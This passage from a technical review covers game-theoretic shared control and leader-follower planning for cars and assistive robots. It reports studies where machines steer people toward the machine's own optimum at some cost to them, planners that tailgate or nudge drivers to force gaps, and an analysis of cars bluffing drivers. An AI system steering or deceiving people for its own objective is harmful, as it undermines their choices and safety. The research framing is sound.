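An engineer who ignores the machine gets a different estimate of the driver's weight. A person acting alone with weight $q$ corrects $q/(1+q)$ of the error, so the engineer would infer a weight of 1/2 from a correction of 1/3, and 1/5 from a correction of 1/6. If the driver's correction fell from 1/3 to 1/6 because the aid became stronger, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the driver cared less about the lane.

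Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, estimates the person's costs from data on both players. The algorithm first fits both players' gains, updating them with every measurement. Older data count for less, with a measurement's influence halving after about 46 more have arrived. Once the gains are known, the equilibrium conditions become linear equations in the unknown cost weights, and the algorithm looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying them.

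The designer then specifies an overall objective for the person and the machine together. The algorithm searches for the machine's weights that best serve this objective, given that both players will settle into the equilibrium those weights produce. Varga describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the right aid depends on the person, whose behaviour depends on the aid. His solution is to keep repeating the estimation and the design during operation.

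Steering data never determine the weights completely. Doubling all of a player's weights does not change the player's behaviour, so engineers usually fix the effort weight at 1. Even then, *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear—Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) shows that many combinations of weights can fit the same behaviour. In a continuous-time game with no time limit, no noise and a single error variable, if the person may also care about the machine's effort, with weight $r$, the observed gains determine only the sum $q^P + r (K^M)^2$. A driver who cares a lot about the error can therefore steer exactly like one who cares less about it but also wants to reduce the machine's effort.

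Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, set $r$ to zero because people have no reason to spare a robot effort. This assumption seems safe for a steering motor, though they note that it may not hold between humans or with social robots. They also point out that earlier methods that assume an endless game cannot recover the weights when the person performs perfectly, because there is no error to compare the effort with.

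Varga tested the adaptive design on a simulated road-maintenance vehicle, where the machine steers and a person controls an arm mounted on the vehicle. Halfway through a two-minute run, the weight the simulated operator placed on the arm's error dropped from 50 to 0.5, as it might through fatigue or fog. The tracking error with an aid that re-estimated the operator every second was about a tenth of the error with a fixed aid. Tracking was also more accurate with the adaptive aid in a trial with a human operator using a joystick, but Varga reports neither the number of participants nor any statistics. A larger user study was still being planned.

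In the simulation, the operator's weight on the error fell because the script lowered it. If help itself makes people care less about the error, an aid like this could reinforce the problem by responding to reduced effort with more help, which would reduce effort further.

### Tests of human–machine interaction

Giving people less help than they need can keep them from slacking, according to Drnach and Ting (2019) in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*. They discuss a controller that Li, Carboni and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A person holds the robot's handle and moves it to a target. The robot compares the handle's motion with the motion it predicted, and uses the difference to estimate how the person's force depends on the error. It can then make up for a shortfall, leave some error so that the person has to work, or push the handle away from the target as a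 challenge. In tests with healthy people, it helped those who were too weak to finish the movement and began to oppose them as they improved.

Hafs and colleagues argue that earlier tests of such controllers mostly checked whether the algorithms worked and did not look closely at how people adapt to them. In their three experiments, participants wore a robot attached to the wrist and bent the wrist up and down to follow a moving target while the robot carried a one-kilogram load. The robot kept re-estimating how much importance each person gave to position error and solved an LQ-type game over a short horizon. Raising an assistance setting from 0 to 1 shifted the robot's penalty from its own effort to the person's.

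The first experiment checked the estimates. Ten people tracked actively for one minute and stayed passive for one minute, in both orders. The estimated weight rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds of active tracking and dropped to near zero when people went passive. Another twenty people then did five trials with the robot's help, alternating with five without it. Differences between people accounted for about 74% of the variation in the estimated weight, so the estimate reflected something fairly stable about each person.

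The same twenty people then worked with four levels of assistance. Their torque fell with each increase in assistance and the robot's rose, as the effort-sharing example predicts. The participants did not become completely passive, even when the robot gave as much assistance as it could. Position error showed no reliable change, although the test had limited power to detect one.

But the estimated weight on position error also fell, at least from the middle setting upwards, when it should have stayed the same if people's cost functions were fixed. In the one-step formula, the weight is the person's correction divided by the remaining error, and here the correction shrank but the error didn't. People may have cared less about accuracy once the robot was taking care of it, or the robot's model of them may have been wrong. Its predictions of their torque were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on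 average, mostly because they were too low. Hafs and colleagues suspect this is because the model leaves out noise in human movement.

At the three lower levels of assistance, people who contributed more than average at one level also tended to do so at the others. This pattern disappeared at full assistance. Hafs and colleagues suggest that the robot took the lead and people became more passive and more alike.

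They conclude that people control their side of the interaction in a way that resembles game theory, but allow that the actual control strategy may differ a lot from the algorithm. The results are good evidence that people adjust to what a robot does, but weaker evidence for a game with fixed human preferences, which is the version engineers solve.

### Do two people reach an equilibrium?

Designers of shared control often justify the equilibrium assumption by citing *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009). Two people sat side by side, and each pushed a handle forward to a wide target against a spring-like force. The stiffness of each spring depended on how far both people steered to the side. Steering to one side counted as cooperating and steering to the other as defecting, and the forces followed a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting made a player's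 own movement easier whatever the partner did, but both players moved more easily if both cooperated than if both defected.

Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and all eight tended strongly towards mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium. Eight other people played alone, with one handle in each hand, and mostly cooperated. In a second game, two players pulled a virtual mass towards a target, each seeing only how far it had moved in one direction. In the four pairs tested, each player mostly pulled in their own direction, as the equilibrium predicts. Four people playing alone pulled diagonally with both hands, which wastes less effort.

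*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* explains that a Nash equilibrium assumes each player knows the other's equilibrium strategy. Braun and colleagues' participants did not know how the forces worked and started out at chance, so they must have learned by trial and error. That makes the result more impressive, but the games were also easy. Defecting takes less effort whatever the partner does, and pulling sideways does not move a player's own cursor closer to its target. People could therefore reach both equilibria without predicting their partner. Later experiments found behaviour compatible with Nash equilibria in matching pennies and coordination games, where the best choice depends on what the partner does.

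Braun and colleagues also contrast their result with ordinary prisoner's dilemmas, in which people choose between stated payoffs and cooperate almost half the time. So findings about forces on a hand may not carry over to choices people think through.

Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested the equilibrium more strictly, using three versions of the force game that had the same Nash equilibrium but differed in how much the first player lost by departing from it. Under the Nash prediction, neither player's behaviour should change between versions, but the first player defected less often when that loss was smaller. The second player, whose forces were the same throughout, behaved the same in all three.

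This fits a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. The probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, U(a))$, where $U$ is its expected payoff and $\beta$ is the player's precision. As $\beta$ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The fit improved further when the model included where each player tended to move before learning the game.

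For shared control, this means that a lapse raises the person's cost less when the aid is strong. In the one-step example, with the machine's correction held fixed, doing nothing raises the person's cost above that of the best response by $\tfrac{2}{9}x^2$ when both weights are 1, but by only $\tfrac{1}{18}x^2$ when the machine's weight is raised to 4. If drivers respond as these players did, a stronger aid would make them fail to act more often, as well as reducing the correction they aim for.

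### When the machine sees less or the driver decides less often

The designs so far assume that the machine can measure every error that matters. Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, drop this assumption for a tractor with a hydraulic arm. The operator can see how far the arm is from its path, but the machine, which steers the tractor, cannot measure this error. Since the operator's joystick movements respond to the error, the machine roughly estimates it from both players' inputs. To find the formula, the designers first solve the game with full information and then replace its two cost functions with a single one that gives nearly the same behaviour.

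Sixteen people without professional experience tried the design on a simulator. The arm's average error was 0.502 metres when the machine did not account for the arm, 0.327 with full information and 0.349 with limited information. The reduction from 0.502 to 0.349 was statistically significant. Participants rated the limited-information machine 7.0 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 3.5 for the machine that did not account for the arm.

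Varga and colleagues also conclude that limited information worked as well as full information, but their equivalence test does not establish this. Both p-values had to be below 0.05, but they were 0.15 and 0.43. The two designs may well perform similarly, but sixteen people were too few to tell.

The design also has a weakness where influence is concerned, because it takes a small joystick movement as a sign of a small error. An operator who has stopped paying attention also moves the joystick very little, so the machine could treat inattention as good control and offer less help just when the operator needs it.

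In *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*, Zhao and Zhu (2024) question a different assumption, that drivers decide as fast as computers. In their model, the machine decides at each of five steps and the driver at only two. The driver follows the quantal response rule. The machine first learns an average model of several kinds of driver, then adjusts it to a particular driver using ten recorded runs.

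In a simulated three-lane road with obstacles, the adjusted machine helped all five types of driver reach their destination. One cautious driver got stuck without help, and the average model alone did not fix this. When simulated drivers slowed down unexpectedly or chose the wrong action, the car arrived one step later. These were favourable conditions, because the simulated drivers followed exactly the decision rule the machine assumed.

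The machine also adopts its estimate of the driver's goals as its own, so in the model their interests conflict only when that estimate is wrong. Zhao and Zhu note that the machine could recommend actions to the driver, but if the driver always followed them, the machine would in effect be driving alone. Zhao and Zhu call this a degenerate case and assume that drivers keep making their own decisions, so the model leaves out over-reliance.

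## Leader-follower games: influence by moving first or committing to a rule

In Zhao and Zhu's shared-control model, the machine leads but works towards its estimate of the driver's goals. A self-driving car that needs a gap in traffic leads for its own benefit, which may leave the driver alongside worse off. Modelling this case as a Stackelberg game makes it easier to solve, because only the car has to predict how the other driver will react.

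### Planning through the driver's response

A well-known planner of this kind comes from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Let $u^M$ now stand for the car's whole plan over a short horizon and $u^P$ for the driver's. For any candidate plan, the planner predicts the driver's best response and then judges the plan by its cost with that response included:

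$$u^{P*}(x, u^M) = \arg\min_{u^P} J^P(x, u^M, u^P), \qquad \min_{u^M} J^M\big(x, u^M, u^{P*}(x, u^M)\big).$$

The inner problem is ordinary optimisation, but the outer one is harder, because every change to the car's plan also changes the driver's response. The planner improves its plan by following the gradient of the car's cost, which has two terms:

$$\frac{dJ^M}{du^M} = \frac{\partial J^M}{\partial u^M} + \frac{\partial J^M}{\partial u^P}\,\frac{\partial u^{P*}}{\partial u^M}.$$

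The first term is the effect of changing the car's plan if the driver's response stays the same. The second is the influence term, which multiplies the change in the driver's response by how much that change affects the car's objective.

The planner can compute the shift without solving the driver's problem again for every small change. At a best response, the slope of the driver's cost is zero, and it has to remain zero after the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

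$$\frac{\partial u^{P*}}{\partial u^M} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 J^P}{\partial (u^P)^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 J^P}{\partial u^P\,\partial u^M}.$$

The driver's response changes a lot if the car's plan strongly affects how much the driver benefits from braking slightly harder, and only a little if even a small departure from the preferred action leaves the driver much worse off. Like the gains in an LQ game, this sensitivity is a local slope, so it doesn't capture a driver's sudden switch from yielding to going.

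Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the driver's cost function as a weighted sum of hand-coded features, such as the distances to lane boundaries and other cars. The weights are fitted to driving recorded in a simulator. The fit allows for noisy choices, as the quantal response rule does, but the planner uses only the driver's single best response.

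Nobody programmed the car to nudge into a lane; it does so because of the influence term. If the planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, that term is zero. Edging towards the other lane then only raises the risk of a collision, so the car waits and merges behind. With the term included, the planner predicts that the driver will brake and open a gap, and the car merges in front. The same optimisation led the car to block two lanes so that the driver moved to a third, and to back up slightly at a junction so that the driver went first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes making the driver switch lanes or go first as specific effects that the car can target.

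In the model, backing up influences the driver by changing the physical situation, since going first carries a smaller penalty for the driver when the car is further from the crossing. Reversing gives the modelled driver no new information, because that driver has no beliefs to change and already knows the car's plan. A real driver might read the movement as a polite "after you", and the car would then benefit from a signal that its planner does not represent. The 2016 user study suggests that the car can influence real drivers in the ways it plans.

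### What the driver has to know

The method depends on the driver having the cost function that the planner uses, moving second, and knowing what the car is about to do. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object most strongly to the last of these, arguing that a driver can anticipate another car's path only a very short time ahead. In the earlier merging example, if the car commits to merging and the driver doesn't notice, each of them ends up with a cost of 10.

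Their own planner has two levels. The upper level solves a game that covers five seconds in half-second steps and describes the two cars only by their relative position and speed and their positions across the road. At each step the driver can respond to the car's current action, but not to its later ones, which makes this a feedback Stackelberg game. The driver's choices are also noisy. The game has only three or four state variables, so the researchers could solve it in advance on a grid of about 74,000 or 227,000 points. The lower level plans the detailed steering half a second ahead and uses the upper game's values to judge where each plan would leave the car.

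In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the lower level alone sped up, then braked and stayed behind the other driver, while the two-level planner got past. In the planner's more detailed version, the car first drove up close behind the driver, because the game predicted that this pressure would make the driver change lanes. If the driver didn't move, the car went round. Tailgating emerged in the same way as nudging did. Fisac and colleagues point out that how considerately the car drives depends on the objective its designers choose, which could include a penalty for making others manoeuvre abruptly.

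The researchers tested whether the two-level planner did better only because it planned further ahead. They extended the simple planner's horizon to two seconds and started it from several initial guesses, but it still failed to overtake. When the simulated driver held a slow, constant speed, this planner braked abruptly to avoid a crash, because at every step it had predicted that the driver would speed up out of its way.

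The influence term could also make things worse. When Fisac and colleagues added it to the lower level of their planner, the car in a difficult merge moved over before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. In other situations the term had no effect. These were a few simulated cases with a simulated driver, so we can't infer from them how often such a planner would fail. They do show that it can fail by acting as if the driver had already agreed to make room.

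The fixed order of play is also questionable, because two drivers at a junction may both think they are leading. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) lets the driver's role change. The simulated driver is either a leader, who expects the self-driving car to yield, or a follower, who picks the plan with the best worst case. The driver infers the car's role from its movements and tends to take the opposite one. The car plans five seconds ahead and allows for the possibility that its own movements may make the driver switch roles.

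He and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. When the car used an ordinary leader-follower rule, a driver who began as leader always crossed first. With the persuasive planner, the car crossed first in 88% of runs. The driver in these runs always switched roles when the car's movements called for it, and the planner's model correctly assumed this. When the model instead put the chance of a switch at 98%, the car crossed first in 79% of runs. At 95% it never did, because the planner allows at most a 2% predicted risk of coming too close.

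Overestimating the driver's flexibility changed the outcome much less. When the planner's model gave the driver a 100% chance of switching but the true chance was only 30%, the car still went first in 78% of runs, far more often than when the planner slightly underestimated the driver's flexibility. No run broke the safety limit, but the drivers were all simulated and differed from the planner's model only in how readily they switched.

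### Why a leader may abandon its plan

Suppose the car has committed to merging and the driver has not braked. The car now does better by backing off, and a driver who knows this has no reason to brake. Moving first helps the leader only if it will stick to its plan even when backing off would be better.

A leader can also have a reason to break its word after the follower has done exactly what it hoped. A small game from Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, shows this with exact numbers. The person chooses a number $h$ and the machine a number $m$, and their costs are

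$$J^P = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

$$J^M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The person would most like $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$, and the machine would most like both numbers to be zero. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives the best responses:

$$h = \tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15}, \qquad m = h.$$

The two lines cross at $(h, m) = (-0.2, -0.2)$, which is the Nash equilibrium. The person's cost there is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.020.

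Now let the machine lead by committing to an action. Each unit it adds to $m$ raises the person's response by 1/3, so the two-term gradient is

$$(m - h) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2h - m) = 0,$$

which gives $h = 2m$. Combined with the person's best response, this puts the machine at $-0.08$ and the person at $-0.16$. The machine's cost falls to 0.016, and the person's falls to 0.108.

But once the person has settled on $-0.16$, the machine can cut its cost to 0.0128 by moving from $-0.08$ to match. If it does, the person's best response moves to about $-0.187$, the machine follows, and they return step by step to the Nash equilibrium, where both are worse off. The machine gains from leading only as long as it stays at $-0.08$, even though a small improvement is always available.

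A receding-horizon planner makes such improvements. It computes its plan as if the driver were responding to all of it, but replaces most of it moments later. The feedback Stackelberg game avoids this inconsistency by giving up long commitments. The leader moves first within each step, and the backward calculation already accounts for its later choices, so it has no reason to depart from them later. However, it cannot gain from a promise or threat that it would later prefer not to carry out.

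### Committing to a rule

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule for reacting to the follower. *Single-Stage Causal Incentive Design via Optimal Interventions*, which calls these inverse Stackelberg games, defines the leader's strategy as a mapping from the follower's decisions to the leader's decisions. A shop that offers a discount on orders above a certain size uses such a rule, since the customer's choice determines the shop's price.

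In the quadratic game, suppose the machine commits to $m = Lh$. The person then chooses $h$ knowing, or finding out, that $m$ will move with it. Near $h = 0$, the person's cost changes at the rate

$$\tfrac{2}{15} - \tfrac{22}{75}L,$$

which is zero when $L = 5/11$. Under that rule, the person's cost becomes approximately $0.096 + 0.397h^2$, which is lowest at $h = 0$. The machine's number is then zero too. The person has minimised their own cost and landed on the machine's favourite point.

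The rule removes the person's reason to move away from the machine's optimum. If the machine held $m$ at zero, the person would do best at $h = -0.133$, with a cost of 0.087. Under the rule, moving to $-0.133$ also lowers $m$ to about $-0.061$, which raises the person's cost to 0.103. Geometrically, the rule is a line through the machine's optimum, tangent there to one of the person's cost contours, so every other point on the line is worse for the person. In a game with this shape, the machine can draw such a line through any point where a small change in $m$ would change the person's cost.

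This also requires commitment, although the temptation takes a different form. While the person stays at zero, the machine has nothing to gain by deviating, because it is already at its optimum. But if the person moves, the machine's best response is to match them, and the rule tells it to move less than half as far. A machine that always gave its best response would be following the rule $m = h$. The person could then lead, and would choose the lowest point of

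$$J^P(h,h) = 0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096,$$

which is at $h = 0.2$, with a cost of 0.080 to the person and 0.020 to the machine. So the machine's cost is 0.020 if it always responds optimally, and zero if it holds to a response that is sometimes worse for it.

Software is well suited to this kind of commitment because it can follow a fixed rule without exception. The person can learn the rule without being told, by trying different actions and seeing what happens.

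### Three experiments

Chasnov and colleagues tested this game in three experiments, each with a separate group of 20 people recruited online in 2020. Participants moved a cursor left or right to set $h$ between $-1$ and 1. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, which they had to keep as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action. The program reversed left and right at random between trials so that people could not memorise a good position. Each session took 10 to 14 minutes.

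In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action by gradient descent on its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting, it stayed at its Nash action of $-0.2$. At the fastest, it matched the person's action immediately. People's typical actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting to the human-led outcome of 0.2 at the fastest. The results at the slowest setting differed significantly from the human-led prediction but not from Nash, while those at the fastest differed significantly from Nash but not from the human-led prediction.

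When the machine responds instantly, the person becomes the leader without knowing it, because the bar shows the cost with the machine's reaction already included. That cost is lowest at 0.2. When the machine responds slowly, the bar shows what $h$ costs for a nearly fixed $m$. The person settles at the best response, the machine drifts towards the person, and the two end up near $-0.2$. If people had followed the slope of their own cost with the machine's action held fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where they ended up.

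In the second experiment, the machine estimated the slope of the person's response to its actions. It used a linear rule in pairs of trials, added a small constant in one trial of each pair, and divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own. The machine then adopted the rule that would be best if that slope stayed the same, and repeated the process ten times. But people adapted to each new rule, so the slope changed. In theory, the process settles where each side's estimate of the other is correct, at about $h = 0.28$ and $m = 0.37$. The shift in the machine's rules towards this prediction was statistically significant, but the shift in people's actions was not.

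At that point, the person's cost would be 0.060 and the machine's would be 0.043, more than twice its cost at the Nash equilibrium. Modelling the person more carefully made the machine worse off because it had learned how people would respond to a change in its action, but not to a change in its rule.

In the third experiment, the machine used two rules with slightly different slopes in each pair of trials. It compared its cost under each rule and adjusted the slope in the direction that lowered it. It started from $m = h$, and over ten rounds people's actions moved from near 0.2 to near zero, the machine's optimum. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible.

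The final slopes differed significantly from 5/11, but a small error in the slope matters little. For example, with a slope of 0.5, the person's best action is only 0.017. The machine never had to estimate the person's cost function, which Sadigh and colleagues' planner must do before it can influence anyone. This method needs only repeated trials and a measure of the machine's own success.

### Whether the person is worse off

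Chasnov and colleagues say that the third experiment optimised the machine's cost "at the human's expense". Calculating the costs from the published formulas shows that whether this is true depends on which outcome the result is compared with.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
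| Machine leads with an action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine leads with the rule $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Machine holds its action at zero | −0.13 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.018 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

Participants in the third experiment began with a machine that matched their actions, which let them lead. Compared with that baseline, full steering raised their cost by 20%. In another version, the machine's rule started with a slope of zero, so its action did not respond to the person. That version ended at the same point, but its predicted increase in cost is 10%. If people had started from the Nash equilibrium, the same steering would have cut their cost by a third, and both sides would have gained.

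None of these baselines is obviously the right one. The Nash equilibrium is what happens if neither side can lead, but a designer who could have built a machine that follows can't easily use that equilibrium to justify steering people. The human-led outcome is a natural baseline if people used to lead and lost that position, as these participants did. Anyone who thinks people should choose their own actions may object that the machine's designer picked the outcome, even where the steering lowers people's cost, an objection that the cost function doesn't include.

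Participants would have had trouble noticing the change. The bar showed the square root of the cost, so the predicted rise in cost from 0.080 to 0.096 would have made the bar only about 10% taller, and that growth would have been spread over 20 trials in which left and right kept switching.

### How far the results apply

The pattern does not depend on the exact costs. Chasnov and colleagues repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs and found the same shifts. They also repeated the third experiment with nine machine optima, and the machine steered people to each one. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version of the study in 2025.

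Two follow-up studies come from the same laboratory. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the person, the machine or both a two-dimensional action, with 30 people in each version. People again moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led outcome as the machine adapted faster. In another version, the screen showed a map of the costs at nearby cursor positions, calculated with the machine's action held fixed, and people moved back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map was accurate only if the machine stayed still, so it was misleading when the machine was about to react. Even in this simple task, people's actions depended on how the screen presented their costs as well as on the costs themselves.

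The other follow-up used a rule to help the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), both players share one cost function, but only the person sees its value. The machine keeps a guess $(\hat h, \hat m)$ at the best pair of actions. In one trial it holds its action at $\hat m$ and sets $\hat h$ to the person's response. In the other it uses the rule $m = (h - \hat h) + \hat m$. The person has no reason to move away from a correct guess, but their response to a wrong one moves the machine's action towards a better value, which becomes the new $\hat m$. With the study's simple cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}(h^2 + m^2)$, the error in $\hat m$ should halve each round once $\hat h$ is correct. The machine's guesses converged on the optimum for 80 people with one-dimensional actions and for three groups of 20 with more dimensions.

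A reaction rule can therefore lead a person to their own optimum or to someone else's, depending on the objective that the designers gave the machine. In both cases, the person tries to keep the display small.

Isa and colleagues describe the prescribed cost as a key limitation of their experiments. Outside the laboratory, people don't see their costs displayed as a single number. Their costs can also change, which a prescribed cost rules out. In their wrist-robot experiments, Hafs and colleagues had to estimate how much people cared about accuracy, and the estimate fell when the robot helped more. Braun and colleagues found that people who felt the forces on their hands played equilibrium strategies without a cost bar, which suggests that the display isn't essential for simple movements. But they tested only Nash equilibria, and their games did not include a partner that learned how to steer.

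People in these experiments could also explore without penalty, sweeping the cursor back and forth for 20 seconds while watching the bar. A driver at a merge gets one attempt, and finding out what the other car does when nobody yields may mean a crash. That makes it hard to learn a machine's rule by trial and error, so the machine would have to make its rule known in some other way. The experiments are a better guide to settings where people interact with a system hundreds of times and mistakes do little harm.

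The steering in the third experiment also relied on people minimizing their cost on each trial. If a participant had kept $h$ at 0.2 whatever the bar did, the machine's best slope would have been 1, so it would have stayed close to its starting rule and the person's cost would have stayed near 0.080. Doing this after the machine had already reached the 5/11 rule would have raised the person's cost at first, to about 0.112 per trial instead of 0.096, until the machine gradually adjusted. Participants couldn't see the machine's action, so they had little reason to try either approach.

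## Games with hidden intentions and beliefs

A car that plans its actions by predicting a driver's response needs information about what the driver wants, which it usually lacks on the road. The driver also knows little about the car. A partially observed game can model what each side doesn't know, but it is far easier to solve when only the car lacks information.

### Learning what a person wants

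Suppose the person has one of a few possible goals, and the machine has a model of how someone with each goal behaves. The machine can then treat the person as part of the environment, with the goal as a hidden part of the state. That leaves a problem with a single decision-maker, which engineers call a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine keeps a belief $b_t(g)$, the probability it gives to each goal $g$. When the person takes action $u_t^P$ in state $x_t$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

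$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{P(u_t^P \mid x_t, g)\, b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u_t^P \mid x_t, g')\, b_t(g')}.$$

An action changes the machine's belief about a person's goal only if people with different goals would take that action with different probabilities. On an open stretch of road, drivers who would let a car in and drivers who wouldn't both keep their speed, so the machine learns nothing about their goals by watching them. If the machine's car edges towards the lane line, the two groups may start to behave differently from each other.

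In the earlier merging example, merging costs the car 0 if the driver yields and 10 if the driver keeps going, while waiting costs 2. Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.5 to the driver yielding. Merging then has an expected cost of 5, so the car waits. Now suppose the car can edge over first, and that yielding drivers brake in response with probability 0.8 and stubborn ones with probability 0.1 (these numbers are invented). If the driver brakes, the car's belief that the driver will yield rises to 0.89, and the expected cost of merging falls to 1.1, so the car merges. If the driver doesn't brake, the belief falls to 0.18 and the car waits. The average cost is now 1.6 instead of 2, so edging over is worthwhile if it adds a cost of less than 0.4.

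This car probes because the information helps it perform its task better later. A designer can also reward the machine directly for gathering information. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two approaches. A 2016 method by Sadigh and colleagues rewards a car for observations that improve its model of the driver, whereas in the 2025 planner information has value only insofar as it helps with the task. A separate reward for information needs a weight, and if the weight is too high, the machine may keep probing after the information has stopped being useful.

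*Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the leader's usual goal with learning which of a few candidate cost functions the follower has, and keeps only a cost on the leader's control inputs. The follower tracks some function of the leader's path, with noise. The leader works out the average path the follower would take under each candidate, then chooses movements that push these averages apart, concentrating on the two candidates that are hardest to distinguish. The LQ form makes this easier because the leader's movements change the follower's average path but not the spread around it. In simulated chases, the leader identified the right candidate faster with this method than with random movements.

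### Steering people towards revealing choices

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* applies the same idea to longer tasks. The robot has a set of policies for each goal the person might have. For any state, it averages the policies for each goal and adds up how much the averages disagree about the person's next action:

$$M(x) = \sum_{g < g'} D\big(\bar\pi_g(\cdot \mid x),\, \bar\pi_{g'}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

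where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. States with high disagreement are "critical decision points". The robot looks several moves ahead and chooses actions that make progress on the task while leading the person towards such states.

In the first test, a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. The robot favoured steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water. These steps are rarely wasted, and they leave fewer shared steps for the person, who then has to do something specific to fewer recipes. If the robot is unsure whether the meal is oatmeal or a parfait, it fetches the spoon, and the person's next move is to get either salt or sugar. If the person gets sugar, the robot can infer that the meal is a parfait.

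A correct sequence took 18.7 steps on average. In simulation, the pair needed 0.70 extra steps with this method, 7.02 with the 2016 information-gathering method, 9.46 with a version that ignored earlier actions, and 11.0 with a method that updates its belief but doesn't steer the person. The researchers had to adapt this last method to turn-taking, though, because its designers had assumed that both partners act at once.

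The second test was hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, one of them under human control. The hider followed one of several routes, fled if it saw the seeker, and then resumed its route. The seeker showed itself so that the hider fled towards a point where the routes diverged, then slipped out of view and watched which way the hider went. On real robots, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. Random searching took 39 steps longer, and simply closing the distance took 24 steps longer.

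The "person" in these tests was either a simulation or a researcher, who drove the hider along a prepared route. In two cooking trials with a real robot, a researcher played the cook. The new method needed one extra step in one trial and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. The method assumes that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal and always take their turn. It also needs a list of their possible goals and policies in advance.

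In both games, the person's policy stays fixed and the robot changes only the situation. This assumption is reasonable in the kitchen game, where the cook has nothing to lose if the robot understands them. The hider has something to lose, but never considers why the seeker appeared. A human player who worked out why could take a false turn at the junction, and the robot would treat that turn as evidence of the hider's route.

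### When the driver draws conclusions too

Suppose a driver gives a probability of 0.3 that the car alongside is assertive and 0.7 that it is courteous. Assertive cars nudge towards the lane line with probability 0.9, and courteous ones with probability 0.2. If the car nudges, the driver's belief that it is assertive becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66.$$

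A driver who yields to cars that are probably assertive will now yield. The manufacturer of the courteous cars could take advantage of this by making them nudge every time. But if drivers know about the change, the belief after a nudge is

$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.7} \approx 0.28.$$

The bluff stops working because courteous cars now nudge more often than assertive ones, so a nudge slightly lowers the driver's belief that the car is assertive.

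| Behaviour of courteous cars | Driver's belief after a nudge | Driver's belief after no nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge 20% of the time | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Always nudge, and drivers know | 0.28 | 1 |
| Always nudge, but drivers still assume 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Courteous cars can still bluff successfully if they do it less often. If drivers yield whenever they believe the probability that a car is assertive is at least 0.5, courteous cars can nudge up to about 39% of the time, and drivers who know this will still yield to every nudge. Above that rate, drivers stop yielding to any nudge, even from assertive cars.

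A driver who knows the policy can be wrong about a particular car, but not on average. In the first row of the table, 41% of cars nudge, which raises the driver's belief to 0.66, and 59% don't, which lowers it to 0.05. The weighted average is 0.3, the driver's starting belief. This holds for any rate of nudging that drivers know about, and a similar limit applies to persuasion by messages. To shift drivers' beliefs on average, the manufacturer needs them to be mistaken about how its cars behave, as in the last row. This calculation leaves out how people adapt over many encounters, which determines how long they would stay mistaken.

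### Beliefs about beliefs

The car also needs to estimate what the driver believes. A nudge is pointless if the driver isn't looking or is already sure that the car is courteous. So a driver who sees a nudge learns something about the car's estimate of the driver's beliefs. The car can take that into account, the driver can allow for the car doing so, and this regress has no natural end. In general, a player may have to base each action on everything it has ever observed.

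Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, build up the regress one level at a time. They study pursuit games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, in which one player's loss is the other's gain and each player has its own noisy sensor. The calculation goes as follows:

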